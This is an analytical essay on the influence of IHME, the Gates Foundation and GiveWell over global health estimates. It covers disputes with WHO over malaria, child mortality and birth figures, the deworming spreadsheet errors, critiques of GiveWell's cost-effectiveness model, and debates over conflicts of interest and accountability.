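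The agreement gives the foundation the right to approve senior hires at IHME, so applicants would know that a funder could reject them. If the foundation uses that right, IHME's leaders will tend to agree with it without being pressured later. A donor that commits hundreds of millions of dollars will naturally care who is in charge, and the agreement doesn't prove that the foundation ever blocked an appointment or rewrote a press release.

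Criticism has also gone the other way. In 2014 Gates called Murray "supergood" but said that Murray liked controversy and was "not absolutely the perfect person" to run the standard database.

Both organisations refused The Nation's interview requests and did not answer most of its emailed questions. An IHME spokesperson first asked who was making the criticisms and where they had appeared. After the magazine sent several scholarly reviews, IHME replied that the criticism was not new and was welcome as a way to improve. It defended its estimates as transparent, pointed to its published uncertainty ranges, and said that alternative estimates existed for nearly everything it published. None of this dealt with hiring or press releases.

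### The 2012 evaluation

Some of the same complaints had reached the Gates Foundation eight years earlier, in 2012, when it and the University of Washington hired external evaluators to examine IHME. According to The Nation, the evaluators found that the institute was "not consistent in when and to whom it shares methods, data sources, authorship", and that others saw this as a lack of transparency. They also concluded that IHME's resources had created "an unhealthy imbalance in the field", and called on the foundation, as the main funder, to improve accountability and transparency.

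Evaluators usually have some reason to go easy on the people who hire them, so criticism in a commissioned evaluation deserves more weight than praise would. This evaluation's criticism also came early, five years after IHME opened, and agrees with what named critics said later. WHO's eventual withdrawal from the GBD involved a similar dispute over access to data and methods.

The foundation would not tell The Nation whether or how it had acted on the recommendations. It raised IHME's annual funding with each later core grant, which suggests that it did not see the imbalance as a reason to give less. It may have thought that better estimates were worth the imbalance. It may also have privately pressed IHME to share more.

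### Officials who use estimates they don't trust

Unlike IHME or UNICEF, health ministries run the services that the estimates are supposed to improve. *In the eye of the beholder* (Pisani and Kok, 2017) quotes officials from several regions on how they treat figures from WHO, IHME and other international producers. A Latin American official called global estimates "completely useless for planning, but they are useful for political lobbying". An African official said that a ministry that had just finished a household survey didn't want to hear about an estimate. A European official complained that international agencies asked for data and then published results without showing them to the country first.

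The Latin American official's remark complicates attempts to trace influence. An official who cites a burden estimate to get money from the finance ministry may have chosen the programme first and looked for a number afterwards. A researcher counting citations would still record a success for the estimate. Murray has made the same point about academics. In a 2015 biography, he accuses a researcher of putting child mortality 10% above his own figure because "Deaths are money" for child health programmes.

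Pisani and Kok also describe more direct pressure from some global health funds, which withdraw money from countries that miss numerical targets and use international estimates to judge whether they have. A ministry in that position has to care about the estimate even if it thinks the modelling is misleading.

An example from Indonesia in *In the eye of the beholder* suggests what persuades officials. Around 2010 the government largely ignored HIV estimates made in Geneva. The health ministry then led a national process that included academics, non-government organisations, the police and the narcotics control board. The participants contributed data, argued about methods and agreed on a result, which was widely accepted. The people who had to act on the numbers had seen how they were made and had been able to object. The paper is an opinion piece and its quotations are not a random sample,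 but the officials had little obvious reason to flatter anyone.

AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, has surveyed policymakers on a much larger scale. Its *New Marketplace of Ideas for Policy Change report shows how external sources* (2015) describes a 2014 survey that asked nearly 6,750 policymakers and practitioners in 126 countries about the influence of more than 100 outside assessments, ranging from international rankings to conditional aid programmes. AidData's *Who do developing world leaders listen to and why?* mentions one test that poorer countries must pass to qualify for hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. A government that studies its score on such a test could be interested in the analysis, the money or both.

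The latest survey, *Listening to Leaders 2025* (Custer, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2025), asked leaders in government, business and civil society which partner organisations had influenced their decision to pursue a particular policy. Of those who had worked with the Global Fund, 92% called it quite or very influential, the highest score of any partner, compared with an average of 72%. Gavi and WHO were also in the top ten.

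The large health funders seem to affect what governments choose to do, but the survey scores don't show how much of that influence came from their analysis. Respondents listed resources, along with respect and relationships, among the main things that made a partner influential. Only people who had received advice or assistance from a partner could rate it, which leaves out anyone it had turned away. The response rate was only 6.6%, or 3,250 people out of about 49,000. The Gates Foundation, a major donor to both the Global Fund and Gavi, was one of the survey's many funders.

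### What funders ask their grantees

The Center for Effective Philanthropy is a US organisation that surveys grantees on behalf of their funders. Funders often tell it that they don't need a survey because their grantees are completely open with them. The center says this is "just not true", and quotes anonymous comments that it thinks a grantee would be unlikely to make directly to a funder. The center has an interest in making this claim because it conducts such surveys, but the UNICEF official's account supports the claim.

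Its first survey for the Gates Foundation went to more than a thousand grantees, and about two thirds replied. The foundation's chief executive, Jeff Raikes, reported the results in a 2010 letter, which Chalkbeat's *Grantees tell Gates Foundation it’s not easy to work with* (2010) summarises. Grantees rated the foundation well for advancing knowledge and policy in their fields, but below average on nearly everything else. They found its decisions confusing and its staff often unresponsive, and many thought it didn't understand their goals. Raikes called the results "sobering", according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Gates Apologizes Again for Lack of Communication*.

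Grantees will evidently criticise even a very large funder if someone else collects the answers. But telling a funder that its strategy or its estimate of malaria deaths is wrong could be much riskier for a grantee than complaining about slow emails, which is fairly safe.

By 2014 a consultancy, ORS Impact, was running a shorter version of the survey, and 2,000 of 2,647 grantees replied. The Gates Foundation counted a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale as favourable. By that measure, 76% felt comfortable approaching the foundation about a problem, and 71% thought it was keeping its promise of candid dialogue. About 5% of respondents, roughly 100, were clearly uncomfortable raising a problem, and the overall figures can't show whether they were the ones with a serious disagreement.

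Two other results complicate the idea that grantees simply follow the foundation. Only 52% rated it favourably for explaining its goals and strategy clearly, and grantees who can't tell what a funder wants will find it hard to do it, whether from fear or conviction. The share who thought the foundation understood their strategies well fell from 57% in 2013 to 49% in 2014, which suggests that grantees had trouble persuading the foundation too. Grantees whose main contact had recently changed also gave lower ratings on almost every question, so a grantee's freedom to disagree may depend a good deal on which member of staff it deals with.

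None of the 22 survey questions in 2014 asked whether grantees had changed their priorities to get the money. Answers to that question from a few thousand Gates grantees would be more useful than another measure of how quickly staff reply, and more useful still alongside answers from other funders' grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Eddie and Jules Trump Family Foundation* (2022) mentions that the Center's survey reports can compare a funder with more than 350 others.

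GiveWell first sent its grantees an anonymous survey in July 2024. GiveWell (2025) reports that 32 of 55 people replied and rated its investigation process 4.2 out of 5. In a group that small, respondents who described their grants in any detail might have been easy to identify. Most of the complaints concerned timing and communication, but some respondents wanted clearer criteria and better warning of changes to the funding bar.

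The second survey produced an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. Of the 122 people surveyed, 80 replied. GiveWell reports that 22 of the 122 had been through an investigation that ended without a grant, and only five of them replied, compared with 75 of the other 100. If the 17 unsuccessful applicants who did not reply had given an average rating of 2, the overall rating would have been about 4.1. Nine respondents praised GiveWell for moving quickly to help charities through the US aid cuts, so some of the improvement may reflect gratitude for money at a bad time.

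Respondents gave GiveWell high scores for honesty and for treating them as experts in their field. Five said they had gained something besides funding or suggestions about their programmes, such as data from similar work or advice on monitoring. Advice that a charity finds useful is slight evidence that GiveWell persuades its grantees. Neither set of published results covers whether grantees believe GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates or accept its moral weights. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would run the same programme if another donor offered the same amount with no conditions.

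## Rival estimates and outside checks for error

It is easier for a grantee to question a funder's number when someone else has published a different one. In global health the UN agencies have often done so. Several of IHME's estimates have differed enormously from theirs, and later evidence sometimes shows who was closer. The fullest account of these disputes comes from Mathers, who ran WHO's rival estimates and may have noticed IHME's mistakes more readily than WHO's own. These are some of the largest disagreements:

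| Estimate | IHME | WHO or other UN bodies | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1.24 million | 655,000 | Unsettled, but gives IHME some support on adults |
| Pneumonia deaths under age five, 2010 | 0.85 million | 1.4 million | Unsettled |
| Deaths at ages 5 to 14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1.44 million | Favours the UN |
| Tuberculosis cases in children, 2012–2013 | Under 200,000 | 530,000 | Countries had already reported about 350,000 |
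| Births in China, 2016 | 11.3 million | 16.8 million | China's official count favours the UN |

### Malaria deaths among adults

IHME published its malaria estimate in February 2012, several months before the rest of the 2010 GBD. *Global malaria mortality between 1980 and 2010* (2012) reported about twice as many deaths as WHO and a significant burden among adults. According to NEJM Clinician, 714,000 of the 1.24 million deaths were in children, which leaves more than half a million among older people. WHO estimated fewer than 100,000 deaths at age five or over, so that age group accounts for more than 70% of the gap. Most specialists believed that people who survive repeated infections in childhood become largely immune.

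The dispute was mainly about verbal autopsy, the interviews with bereaved families. These are unreliable for fevers because relatives describe malaria, typhoid and meningitis in much the same way. Small errors can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 adults in a district die with a fever, 50 of them from malaria. If analysts identify all 50 correctly but also blame malaria for 10% of the other 950 deaths, they will count 145 malaria deaths, nearly three times the true number.

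Researchers can correct for such errors if they have interviews about deaths whose real cause is known. IHME relied partly on a collection of more than 12,000 hospital deaths. But *Reflections on the Global Burden of Disease 2010 Estimates* (Byass, de Courten and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that only 100 of these were adult malaria deaths, most of them in India. That is very little evidence for correcting an estimate of hundreds of thousands of deaths, mainly in Africa.

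WHO's low figure for adults was also an estimate. Gelband, Bogoch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Malaria an Important Cause of Death among Adults?* that for most African countries WHO started from a model of deaths in children under five. The method already included assumptions about age, so its results couldn't test them.

Gelband and colleagues take the possibility of many adult deaths seriously. Their best evidence is the Million Death Study, a national survey in India led by one of them, Prabhat Jha. For 2001–2003 it implied 205,000 malaria deaths a year before age 70, about 120,000 of them at ages 15 to 69. WHO estimated 15,000 for all of India in 2006. The Indian study also relied on verbal autopsy, but the deaths it attributed to malaria were concentrated where malaria transmission was high, and their distribution did not match that of dengue, typhoid or meningitis. At research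 sites in Africa, places with more child deaths from malaria also had more adult deaths attributed to it. That pattern would have no obvious explanation if the computer program that assigned the causes there were simply mistaking other fevers for malaria.

More recent evidence also suggests that malaria kills many adults. *Adult malaria mortality during 2019 at Bo Government Hospital, Sierra Leone* reports that one in seven adults admitted with laboratory-confirmed malaria died, though a positive test doesn't prove that malaria caused the death. The paper also cites a national sample of deaths from 2019–2020 in which malaria was a leading cause of adult death. WHO itself attributed about 40% of the 435,000 malaria deaths in 2017 to people aged five or over, up from less than 16% in the disputed estimate for 2010. Some of that increase reflects success in preventing child deaths.

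IHME was probably right that WHO was missing many adult malaria deaths, but nobody has confirmed that there were half a million. Gelband and colleagues want blood tests on people who have died, which would be better evidence than more interviews. The answer matters to donors because GiveWell's model of bed nets also counts older people's survival.

### Disagreements about children

The pneumonia gap worried the Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on childhood vaccines. The foundation brought together IHME, WHO, WHO's advisers and independent experts to explain the gap. They found that the groups had started from different totals for child deaths, included different records and interviews, and used different rules for choosing among several possible causes of death. They recommended that each group run its own method while leaving out one type of data at a time, which would have shown how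 much of the gap came from the data.

According to Mathers, this never happened, because IHME wouldn't share its input data or its software. The foundation paid for most of IHME's work and had called the meeting, so either it couldn't make IHME cooperate or it chose not to insist. In its next edition, IHME did change how it attributed deaths to particular germs, before the experts had published their review.

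For deaths at ages 5 to 14, later analyses of household surveys were much closer to the UN's figure, but IHME has since revised its estimates. *Levels, trends and inequalities in mortality among 5–19-year-olds in Tanzania* compared both sets of estimates with deaths recorded at one long-running research site. Averaged over ages 5 to 19, the UN's estimates of the risk of dying differed from the site's by 2.1 per 1,000 and IHME's by 2.7. At ages 10 to 14, IHME's estimates are now higher than the UN's, and the site's results fell between the two. Data from one site can't show which global total is right, but they do show that IHME's estimates are no longer always lower than the UN's.

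IHME's estimate of fewer than 200,000 tuberculosis cases in children looks like a plain mistake, because health services had reported about 350,000 to WHO the year before. Some of the reported children may have had another illness, since tuberculosis is hard to diagnose in the young, but many others with the disease never reach a clinic.

The dispute about Chinese births began when IHME started making its own population estimates instead of using the UN's. IHME estimated that there were 129 million births worldwide in 2016, 9 million fewer than the UN did, and China accounted for more than half of the difference. Partly as a result, IHME's total for deaths under age five was 600,000 below the UN's 5.6 million. China's statistics bureau had announced 17.86 million births for that year, close to the UN's figure for China and far above IHME's. Some demographers distrust official Chinese birth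 counts, but an error of a third would be very large.

A gap between IHME's figures and another source's is not always a sign of error. *Comparison of HIV/AIDS death estimates for 2019 between GBD 2019 and WHO* found that IHME had 108,668 HIV deaths in 78 countries, while the death records that countries send to WHO had 48,754. The records are a count of reported causes rather than a rival estimate, and doctors sometimes avoid writing HIV on a death certificate. IHME also reassigns deaths from vague causes to more likely ones. These two factors could justify much of the difference, but IHME's figure for children, 3,910 against 292 in the records, still needs a good explanation.

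### Why WHO's staff left the 2010 edition

WHO was a partner in the 2010 GBD when work began in 2007. A core team of 15, nine of them from outside IHME, was supposed to make the scientific decisions. Mathers was one of two members from WHO. Five of the outside members left around 2011 and 2012. Mathers writes that IHME had refused to let them see the primary data and sources or take part in crucial decisions about methods, and told The Nation that WHO's staff weren't willing to sign results they couldn't check.

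WHO did not endorse the results, although its Director-General welcomed the study as an unprecedented effort. WHO staff couldn't be authors of the papers and couldn't work out why IHME's figures differed from theirs. Some of the differences in the table above might have disappeared within months if the two groups had been able to compare spreadsheets.

Other researchers had similar trouble getting data and code from IHME. When Leontine Alkema and a colleague compared IHME's child mortality estimates with the UN's, they repeatedly asked for IHME's database. IHME's staff replied that they were too busy producing the GBD to share the data before submitting their papers. Ten months after publishing its child mortality paper, IHME still hadn't told them when it would release the data. Sam Clark, a demographer at Ohio State University, told The Nation that a request for the code of one of IHME's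 tools led to years of "obfuscation and blatant noncooperation".

IHME's critics don't deny its technical skill. WHO adopted IHME's practice of combining many models for its own estimates of murder rates, and in other cases discussions between the two groups improved both their methods. Pisani and Kok add that competition from IHME and other academics forced some governments and international organisations to re-examine their data and be more open about them. WHO had been the main producer of such numbers for years, and few people could challenge them.

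### The GATHER guidelines

In 2014 an advisory group convened by WHO set up a working group to agree on what producers of health estimates should disclose. The working group, in which IHME took part, produced the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), an 18-item checklist that The Lancet and PLoS Medicine published simultaneously in 2016. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, producers must list their funders, explain how they found and selected their data, make those data available and say how others can get the computer code.

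IHME promised to comply. It now publishes a much more detailed catalogue of its sources, along with code and longer descriptions of its methods, and Mathers acknowledges that this has improved transparency considerably. But outsiders still can't reproduce its results, because most lack the staff or computing power and IHME usually withholds the data used in its models. IHME says some of the data are confidential, which is a fair reason to withhold those records. However, it also refused to give the UN's analysts the rest, which they could have used to test whether the confidential data made any difference.

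A producer can also follow every rule and still be wrong. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* stresses that meeting the GATHER criteria indicates only that readers have the information they need to judge an estimate, not that the estimate is good.

IHME's published uncertainty ranges are similarly limited. Byass and colleagues found that its ranges for diabetes deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where there were hardly any data, were not appreciably wider than those for regions with good records. They concluded that the ranges reflected the workings of the models more than the quality of the data. A health ministry there that took the ranges at face value would think its estimates were about as reliable as those of a country that registers every death.

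### Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

Anyone could check IHME's COVID-19 forecasts without access to its data, because the news reported the death toll every day. IHME's first model fitted a curve to deaths in places where the epidemic had already peaked, and assumed that deaths elsewhere would fall about as quickly as they had risen. In early April 2020 it projected about 60,000 US deaths by August, but the country passed that number before the end of April.

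The projections were influential because they were more optimistic than most others. Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus coordinator, used IHME's charts at a briefing on 31 March. The data scientist Youyang Gu, who reviewed the forecasts, thought that many states had reopened because of them, but this is hard to prove because governors were under heavy pressure to reopen anyway.

IHME replaced the model in early May and nearly doubled its forecast. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, told The Nation that Murray had blamed the increase on reopening instead of saying plainly that the model was new. Murray had answered earlier criticism by writing that "Many people do not understand how modeling works". IHME corrected the method within weeks but explained the change to the public much less satisfactorily.

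IHME later also lowered its estimate of pandemic deaths. In 2022 it estimated 18.2 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a pandemic. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, part of its 2021 Global Burden of Disease study, reduced this to 15.9 million, much closer to WHO's 14.9 million. Others had also estimated excess deaths, so anyone could compare the totals. For example, before relying on estimates by the researchers Karlinsky and Kobak in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) checked them against those of IHME, WHO and The Economist.

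By contrast, events won't show for decades whether IHME's population forecast or the UN's was right. In 2020 IHME projected that the world's population would peak in 2064 at 9.73 billion, earlier and lower than the UN expected. More than 170 scholars and advocates signed a letter to The Lancet objecting to the paper's assumptions. The journal had not published the letter when The Nation reported on it.

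### Red meat and other dietary risks

The GBD also estimates how many deaths are due to risks such as smoking or a poor diet. Its 2017 edition attributed about 25,000 deaths a year to eating unprocessed red meat, and its 2019 edition attributed 896,000. The estimate rose 36-fold because IHME had lowered the amount of red meat it considered harmless to zero, so that every portion counted, and had linked red meat to more diseases, including heart disease and stroke. In a 2022 letter to The Lancet, Alice Stanton and colleagues asked whether such an increase could be reliable.

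Later that year IHME's researchers published a more cautious review. They rated the links between unprocessed red meat and several diseases as weak and found no evidence of a link with stroke. They used a new method called burden of proof, which is deliberately conservative when studies disagree. IHME adopted it in the 2021 GBD. The critics probably had some effect, although IHME was already developing the method.

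The dispute has since widened to include the newest edition, GBD 2023, which Hay and colleagues published in October 2025. *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a 2026 study, compared risk estimates across eight editions, from GBD 2010 to GBD 2023. Estimates for diet and physical inactivity changed the most, while estimates for metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure, were steadier. The changes were large even between different editions' figures for the same year, so IHME's methods must explain much of the instability.

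*Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and DALYs*, an earlier version of the study, reports that a third of the dietary estimates in the 2021 edition fell outside the uncertainty ranges in the 2019 edition. Far fewer should have fallen outside if those ranges had covered the doubts about method, especially since the two editions shared much of their data. A charity that moved into nutrition because of one edition might find that the next no longer supported much of its case.

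### The deworming spreadsheet

GiveWell found the most striking error in this field in someone else's work. In 2006 the Disease Control Priorities Project, a joint venture of the World Bank, WHO and two US organisations, published a report comparing the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. The Gates Foundation gave $3.5 million to produce the report and later $4.4 million to publicise its messages. The report estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, which made it one of the best buys in global health. Advocates cited the figure widely, and GiveWell cited it too.

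In 2011 GiveWell's staff decided to check the DCP2 estimate, partly because it didn't fit what they knew about deworming. They corresponded with six scholars over several months before they obtained the spreadsheet. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* lists five mistakes. The corrected cost was $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the original estimate.

Nearly all the benefit in the original had come from one symptom, lasting cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. For Latin America, the spreadsheet had 45,060 cases among 208,530 schoolchildren, or about 22%. But the table behind it gave the number of children at risk, and only 5% of those children would develop the problem. It also gave that number per million children of that age, not per 208,530. The correct share was

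45,060 × 0.05 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.23%

The spreadsheet also gave the impairment a disability weight of 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness. The correct weight was 0.024, but the GBD's published tables had swapped it with the weight for blocked intestines. Mathers confirmed the swap to GiveWell and said that WHO had already corrected it in its own spreadsheets, though possibly not in every published table. An error in one set of funder-supported numbers had therefore passed into another.

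A simple comparison with the GBD's own figure would have exposed the problem. If 22% of the region's 110 million schoolchildren had a disability that severe, roundworm would have caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among them, but the GBD's figure was 31,000. GiveWell concluded that no worm expert had looked at the calculation independently, even though the chapter's 18 authors included many of the leading specialists. Advocates of deworming had little reason to recheck a number that helped their cause.

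The scholars who had made the estimate reviewed GiveWell's post and confirmed the major errors. GiveWell also disclosed that, in its first email to the spreadsheet's author, it had missed one of the five mistakes and made substantial new ones while trying to add long-term effects. Its final estimate with those effects was $138.28 per DALY. A volunteer, Jonah Sinick, independently estimated $82.54, mainly because he used a lower cost per child. GiveWell thought the corrected official figure was too unfavorable to deworming, which it still considered promising.

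### Critics of GiveWell's model

GiveWell publishes its spreadsheet, so critics don't have to spend months asking for it. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, worked through its objections in a modified copy. In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers*, McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) questioned specific inputs for malaria, cash transfers and deworming, and readers could change the same cells to see how the results changed. The institute had an interest in the outcome, since it favoured StrongMinds, the talking-therapy charity that GiveWell rated below bednets.

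The Happier Lives Institute's most effective criticism of GiveWell was about deworming. GiveWell assumed that dewormed children would earn more for 40 years, with no decline in the benefit. *Deworming and decay* pointed out that the main study GiveWell relied on seemed to show the benefit shrinking over time. Allowing for this would cut the total economic benefit by 60% and put nearly all the deworming charities below the funding bar.

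GiveWell admitted that it had known about the decline and had never publicly explained why it ignored it. It later argued that the decline might be noise, because it rested on three imprecise estimates of income and two of consumption. That is a reasonable objection to treating the decline as certain, but a weak reason to rule it out.

Another group, SoGive, spent about 200 hours on the same deworming programmes. SoGive's *Economic losers* estimated that the programmes were 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 times. Its main reason for the lower estimate was that dewormed children who get better jobs as adults may take them from other people. This disagreement was about how labour markets work, so checking the spreadsheet could not have settled it.

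GiveWell then offered prizes for critiques that could improve its grants, in its Change Our Mind Contest, announced in September 2022. One of the two winners, Noah Haber, argued that a funding bar favours programmes whose estimates are uncertain. Suppose 20 programmes all do 8 times as much good as cash, but GiveWell's estimates for them range from 4 to 12. With a bar of 10, GiveWell would fund only programmes it had overestimated. This bias is worst where the evidence is weakest, and better arithmetic doesn't remove it.

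GiveWell didn't accept all the criticism it received. A health economist writing as Froolow reviewed the whole 2022 model and listed apparent errors. A GiveWell staff member who signed as Andrew replied that each one was either not an error or not worth fixing because the fix would not change any grants. GiveWell also shared an internal document explaining its reasoning. For example, it concluded that Froolow was mistaken in one claim about cash transfers, because GiveWell divides a $1,000 transfer equally among an average household of 4.7 people. GiveWell agreed that the model was badly laid out and hard to follow.

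Leaving an error alone makes sense if it doesn't change GiveWell's grants and the model's only purpose is to guide them. But other donors and charities also use the published figures, and the error could affect their decisions.

In 2023 GiveWell turned to red-teaming, in which staff look for faults in their own organisation's work. This led to larger changes than anything on Froolow's list, including the higher estimate of how many children would have had a net anyway and the decision to stop relying on IHME alone for death rates. An outsider checking formulas would probably have missed the problem with the death rates, because the formulas that used them were correct.

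### What it took to find the errors

An open spreadsheet let outsiders find mistakes of arithmetic and interpretation, as the deworming case shows. It was much less useful for judging a death rate that GiveWell had downloaded from IHME. GiveWell's red team found the problem with IHME's figures by comparing them with household surveys and the UN's estimates, so it succeeded partly because IHME had a competitor. Rival estimates were most useful where someone had new measurements. The surveys of older children favoured one side, while the argument over pneumonia ended with two models and no test to decide between them. The COVID-19 forecasts were corrected fastest because new death counts came out every week.

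Journal review seems to have been a weaker check. The Lancet published most of the disputed GBD papers, some with appendices of around 5,000 pages. Its editor, Richard Horton, argued that publication holds IHME accountable because other scientists can write in to disagree, and the letter about red meat supports that argument. But Peter Byass, who led the 2013 critique, told The Nation that no reviewer was going to notice a mistake on page 3,556. Horton had also accepted a $100,000 prize in 2019 funded by a member of IHME's board, which made the journal look less independent.

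Many GBD figures have no real competitor. WHO takes most of its disability estimates from IHME, so if IHME has misjudged the harm done by depression, WHO's number will probably be wrong too. Researchers who treat IHME's estimates as data can even seem to confirm them. The demographer Stéphane Helleringer described a 2015 study that used IHME's malaria death rates to show that an aid programme distributing bed nets was saving lives. IHME had estimated those death rates partly from the number of bed nets in each area, so places with more nets would have shown fewer deaths whether or not the nets worked. Eran Bendavid, who co-wrote the study, agreed that this was a real problem for the paper and, increasingly, for global health research.

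## Arguments for and against concentrated analytic authority

A research body has analytic authority, roughly speaking, when other people base their decisions on its numbers and often don't look for alternatives. IHME has a lot of this authority in global health, and GiveWell has a lot among donors who care about cost-effectiveness. Eran Bendavid, for example, used IHME's malaria estimates as if they were data because there was little else to use for much of Africa. Some critics would object to this authority even if every number were right, because few of the people affected can challenge the organisations that produce the numbers.

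### Murray's case for an independent institute

Christopher Murray argued for something like IHME several years before it existed. Mathers recounts that after Murray left WHO in 2003, he and two co-authors claimed the agency had a conflict of interest. They argued that WHO's departments compile the figures others use to judge those departments, and that member states press the agency to accept data that make them look good. They concluded that WHO couldn't be trusted to produce unbiased numbers, so someone outside it should do the measuring.

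WHO answered that its constitution obliges it to give sound technical advice, and that it is accountable to its members and consults them. Governments typically get a month to comment on their country's figures and send newer data before WHO publishes. This catches mistakes, since a ministry may know about a survey that WHO has missed, but it also gives governments time to lobby against figures they dislike.

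Mathers defends WHO's record but provides some of the best evidence for Murray's side. Technical departments at WHO sometimes interpreted data to get lower numbers, which suggested that their programmes were working, or higher ones, which helped with fundraising. Mathers had to make them revise the figures before release. So the pressure Murray described was real, although WHO's statisticians could usually resist it. Mathers adds that IHME is in the same position, because its independence depends on its director's willingness to resist the Gates Foundation.

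IHME's defenders also argue that comparable estimates are a public good. *Measuring global health* (Murray and Lopez, 2017) points out that before the GBD, nobody had assessed human health comprehensively, and existing studies looked at single causes. When a separate group counts each disease by its own rules, the deaths can add up to more than the number of people who died. A study that assigns each death one cause avoids this.

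A decision about tobacco shows why that matters to a donor. Michael Bloomberg launched a campaign against smoking in poorer countries in 2007, and the Gates Foundation joined it a year later with $125 million. Reubi (2017), in *A genealogy of epidemiological reason*, quotes specialists who helped set up the campaign and had compared more than six million deaths a year from smoking with three million from AIDS, two million from tuberculosis and one million from malaria. One recalled that Gates read the GBD and the Tobacco Atlas and "did the maths". The figures seem to have persuaded him, though this account comes from people involved in the campaign, and they had several sources besides the GBD.

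IHME's other main argument is that people tend to read a missing estimate as zero. If a table of disease burden has a blank next to depression in Chad, a finance minister will probably not budget for depression. But Max Parkin, who used to work on WHO's cancer estimates, told The Nation that IHME's detailed maps give "the impression that everything is known", which discourages countries from collecting their own data. A donor choosing between diseases this year is better off with a rough number than an implied zero, but a ministry deciding whether to start registering deaths may be better off with the blank.

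### One funder for the programmes and the results

Tichenor and Sridhar make the conflict-of-interest argument against IHME. It has three premises:

1. The Gates Foundation is one of the largest funders of global health programmes, both directly and through bodies such as WHO.
2. It also provides most of the money for the GBD, which others use to judge whether those programmes are working.
3. Governments can't review the GBD's estimates before publication as they can WHO's.

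They conclude that the foundation has outsized control over how the world measures the success of its own spending.

The first two premises have become stronger since they wrote. Much of what anyone knows about health in poor countries comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which are conducted through household interviews. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid for these since 1984, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency in early 2025. The Gates Foundation then provided emergency funding to keep the surveys going for at least three years, according to *Who Pays and Who Counts in Global Health?* (Molenaar 2026). One foundation can therefore pay for a country's malaria nets, the survey that records who slept under them and the model used to estimate malaria deaths. Molenaar thinks the rescue was good but gave more influence to a funder that already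 had a great deal. The rescue was surely better than losing the surveys, which the UN's estimates also depend on.

The best reply is that paying for research is different from dictating its results. IHME's low count of childhood pneumonia deaths was awkward for the foundation, which had to call a meeting to find out why the count differed from WHO's. The meeting would have been unnecessary if the foundation had controlled IHME's results.

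Critics can also too easily find a motive for any number. Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the foundation's commitment to eradicating malaria may have influenced IHME's high estimate of adult malaria deaths. But a low estimate would have looked just as suspicious, because it would have implied that the foundation's nets were working. Since the accusation fits either result, the direction of the estimate is weak evidence for it. The foundation's right to approve IHME's senior hires is much better evidence.

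Giving the job back to WHO wouldn't remove the conflict. When Mathers wrote in 2020, about 80% of WHO's budget came from voluntary contributions and grants, often for purposes the donor had chosen. The Gates Foundation has since become WHO's largest funder. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, call instead for measurement institutions with many funders and democratic governance. That would be an improvement, but these institutions would need funding, and GeekWire noted that the latest Gates gift to IHME came as global health funding was falling sharply.

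### The Lancet and the critics

Shiffman and Shawar (2020), in *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise*, argue that people who promote global health metrics have far more resources and reach than their critics. The promoters have the Gates Foundation's money, IHME's staff and the most widely read journal in the field. The critics have little funding and mostly publish in anthropology, sociology and development journals that few health officials read. As a result, valid criticisms go unheard. The rise of the GBD may owe as much to its backers' resources as to its merits, so the spread of IHME's figures is weaker evidence of their quality than it would be if both sides had similar resources. This doesn't imply that the estimates are wrong, and Shiffman and Shawar say that they use the estimates.

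The Lancet is their main example. Other researchers cite GBD papers very often, which raises the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its average article is cited. The Nation reported that the impact factor had doubled in a decade, and that Murray had published more than 100 papers in a journal where most scholars are lucky to publish one. *Global health disruptors* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2018) reports that the Gates Foundation pays to make the main GBD papers free to read, which helps them collect citations. An editor could sincerely believe in the science and still have an incentive to publish the next edition. The Lancet's editor, Richard Horton, acknowledges a "very special relationship" with IHME but says he publishes its work because it is good science.

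Shiffman and Shawar's article is awkward for their argument, because The Lancet published it. The journal also published McCoy and colleagues' study of the Gates Foundation's grants and the letter that challenged IHME's estimate for red meat. Critics sometimes have wealthy backers too, and the Open Society Foundations, founded by the billionaire George Soros, helped pay for the article. Still, a few pages of criticism don't balance a long series of papers that appears with every edition. In 2013 Horton defended IHME's arrival by saying that the field needed to be "diverse and vigorously contested", and Shiffman and Shawar quote him to argue that this now applies to IHME.

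They want institutions like IHME to be accountable, which means being open about what they do, giving the people affected some control over them, and facing consequences when they do harm. IHME has become more open since it adopted the GATHER guidelines, but there is little evident progress on the other two. A health ministry that loses a grant because of a bad estimate can complain, but it can't replace IHME's board or reduce its budget.

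### National data systems

Another complaint is that global modelling weakens the national data systems that are supposed to replace it. As Shiffman and Shawar describe it, officials in a poor country see a foreign institute produce estimates for them from very little data, and conclude that keeping their own records isn't worth the cost. The country then depends on outsiders for information about its own population. The data it does collect are mostly those that global organisations want for tracking their goals.

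The claim that GBD estimates discourage governments from building death registration systems is plausible, but critics offer little direct evidence for it. A convincing example would be a ministry that dropped its plans for such a system because the GBD already covered the country. Registration was poor in much of Africa long before IHME existed, and governments have many other reasons to neglect something expensive whose benefits take years to arrive. There is also some evidence that IHME can help countries. *Recommendations to plan a national burden of disease study* lists advantages of working with IHME and argues that countries with few resources can share their data with the institute in a way that benefits both.

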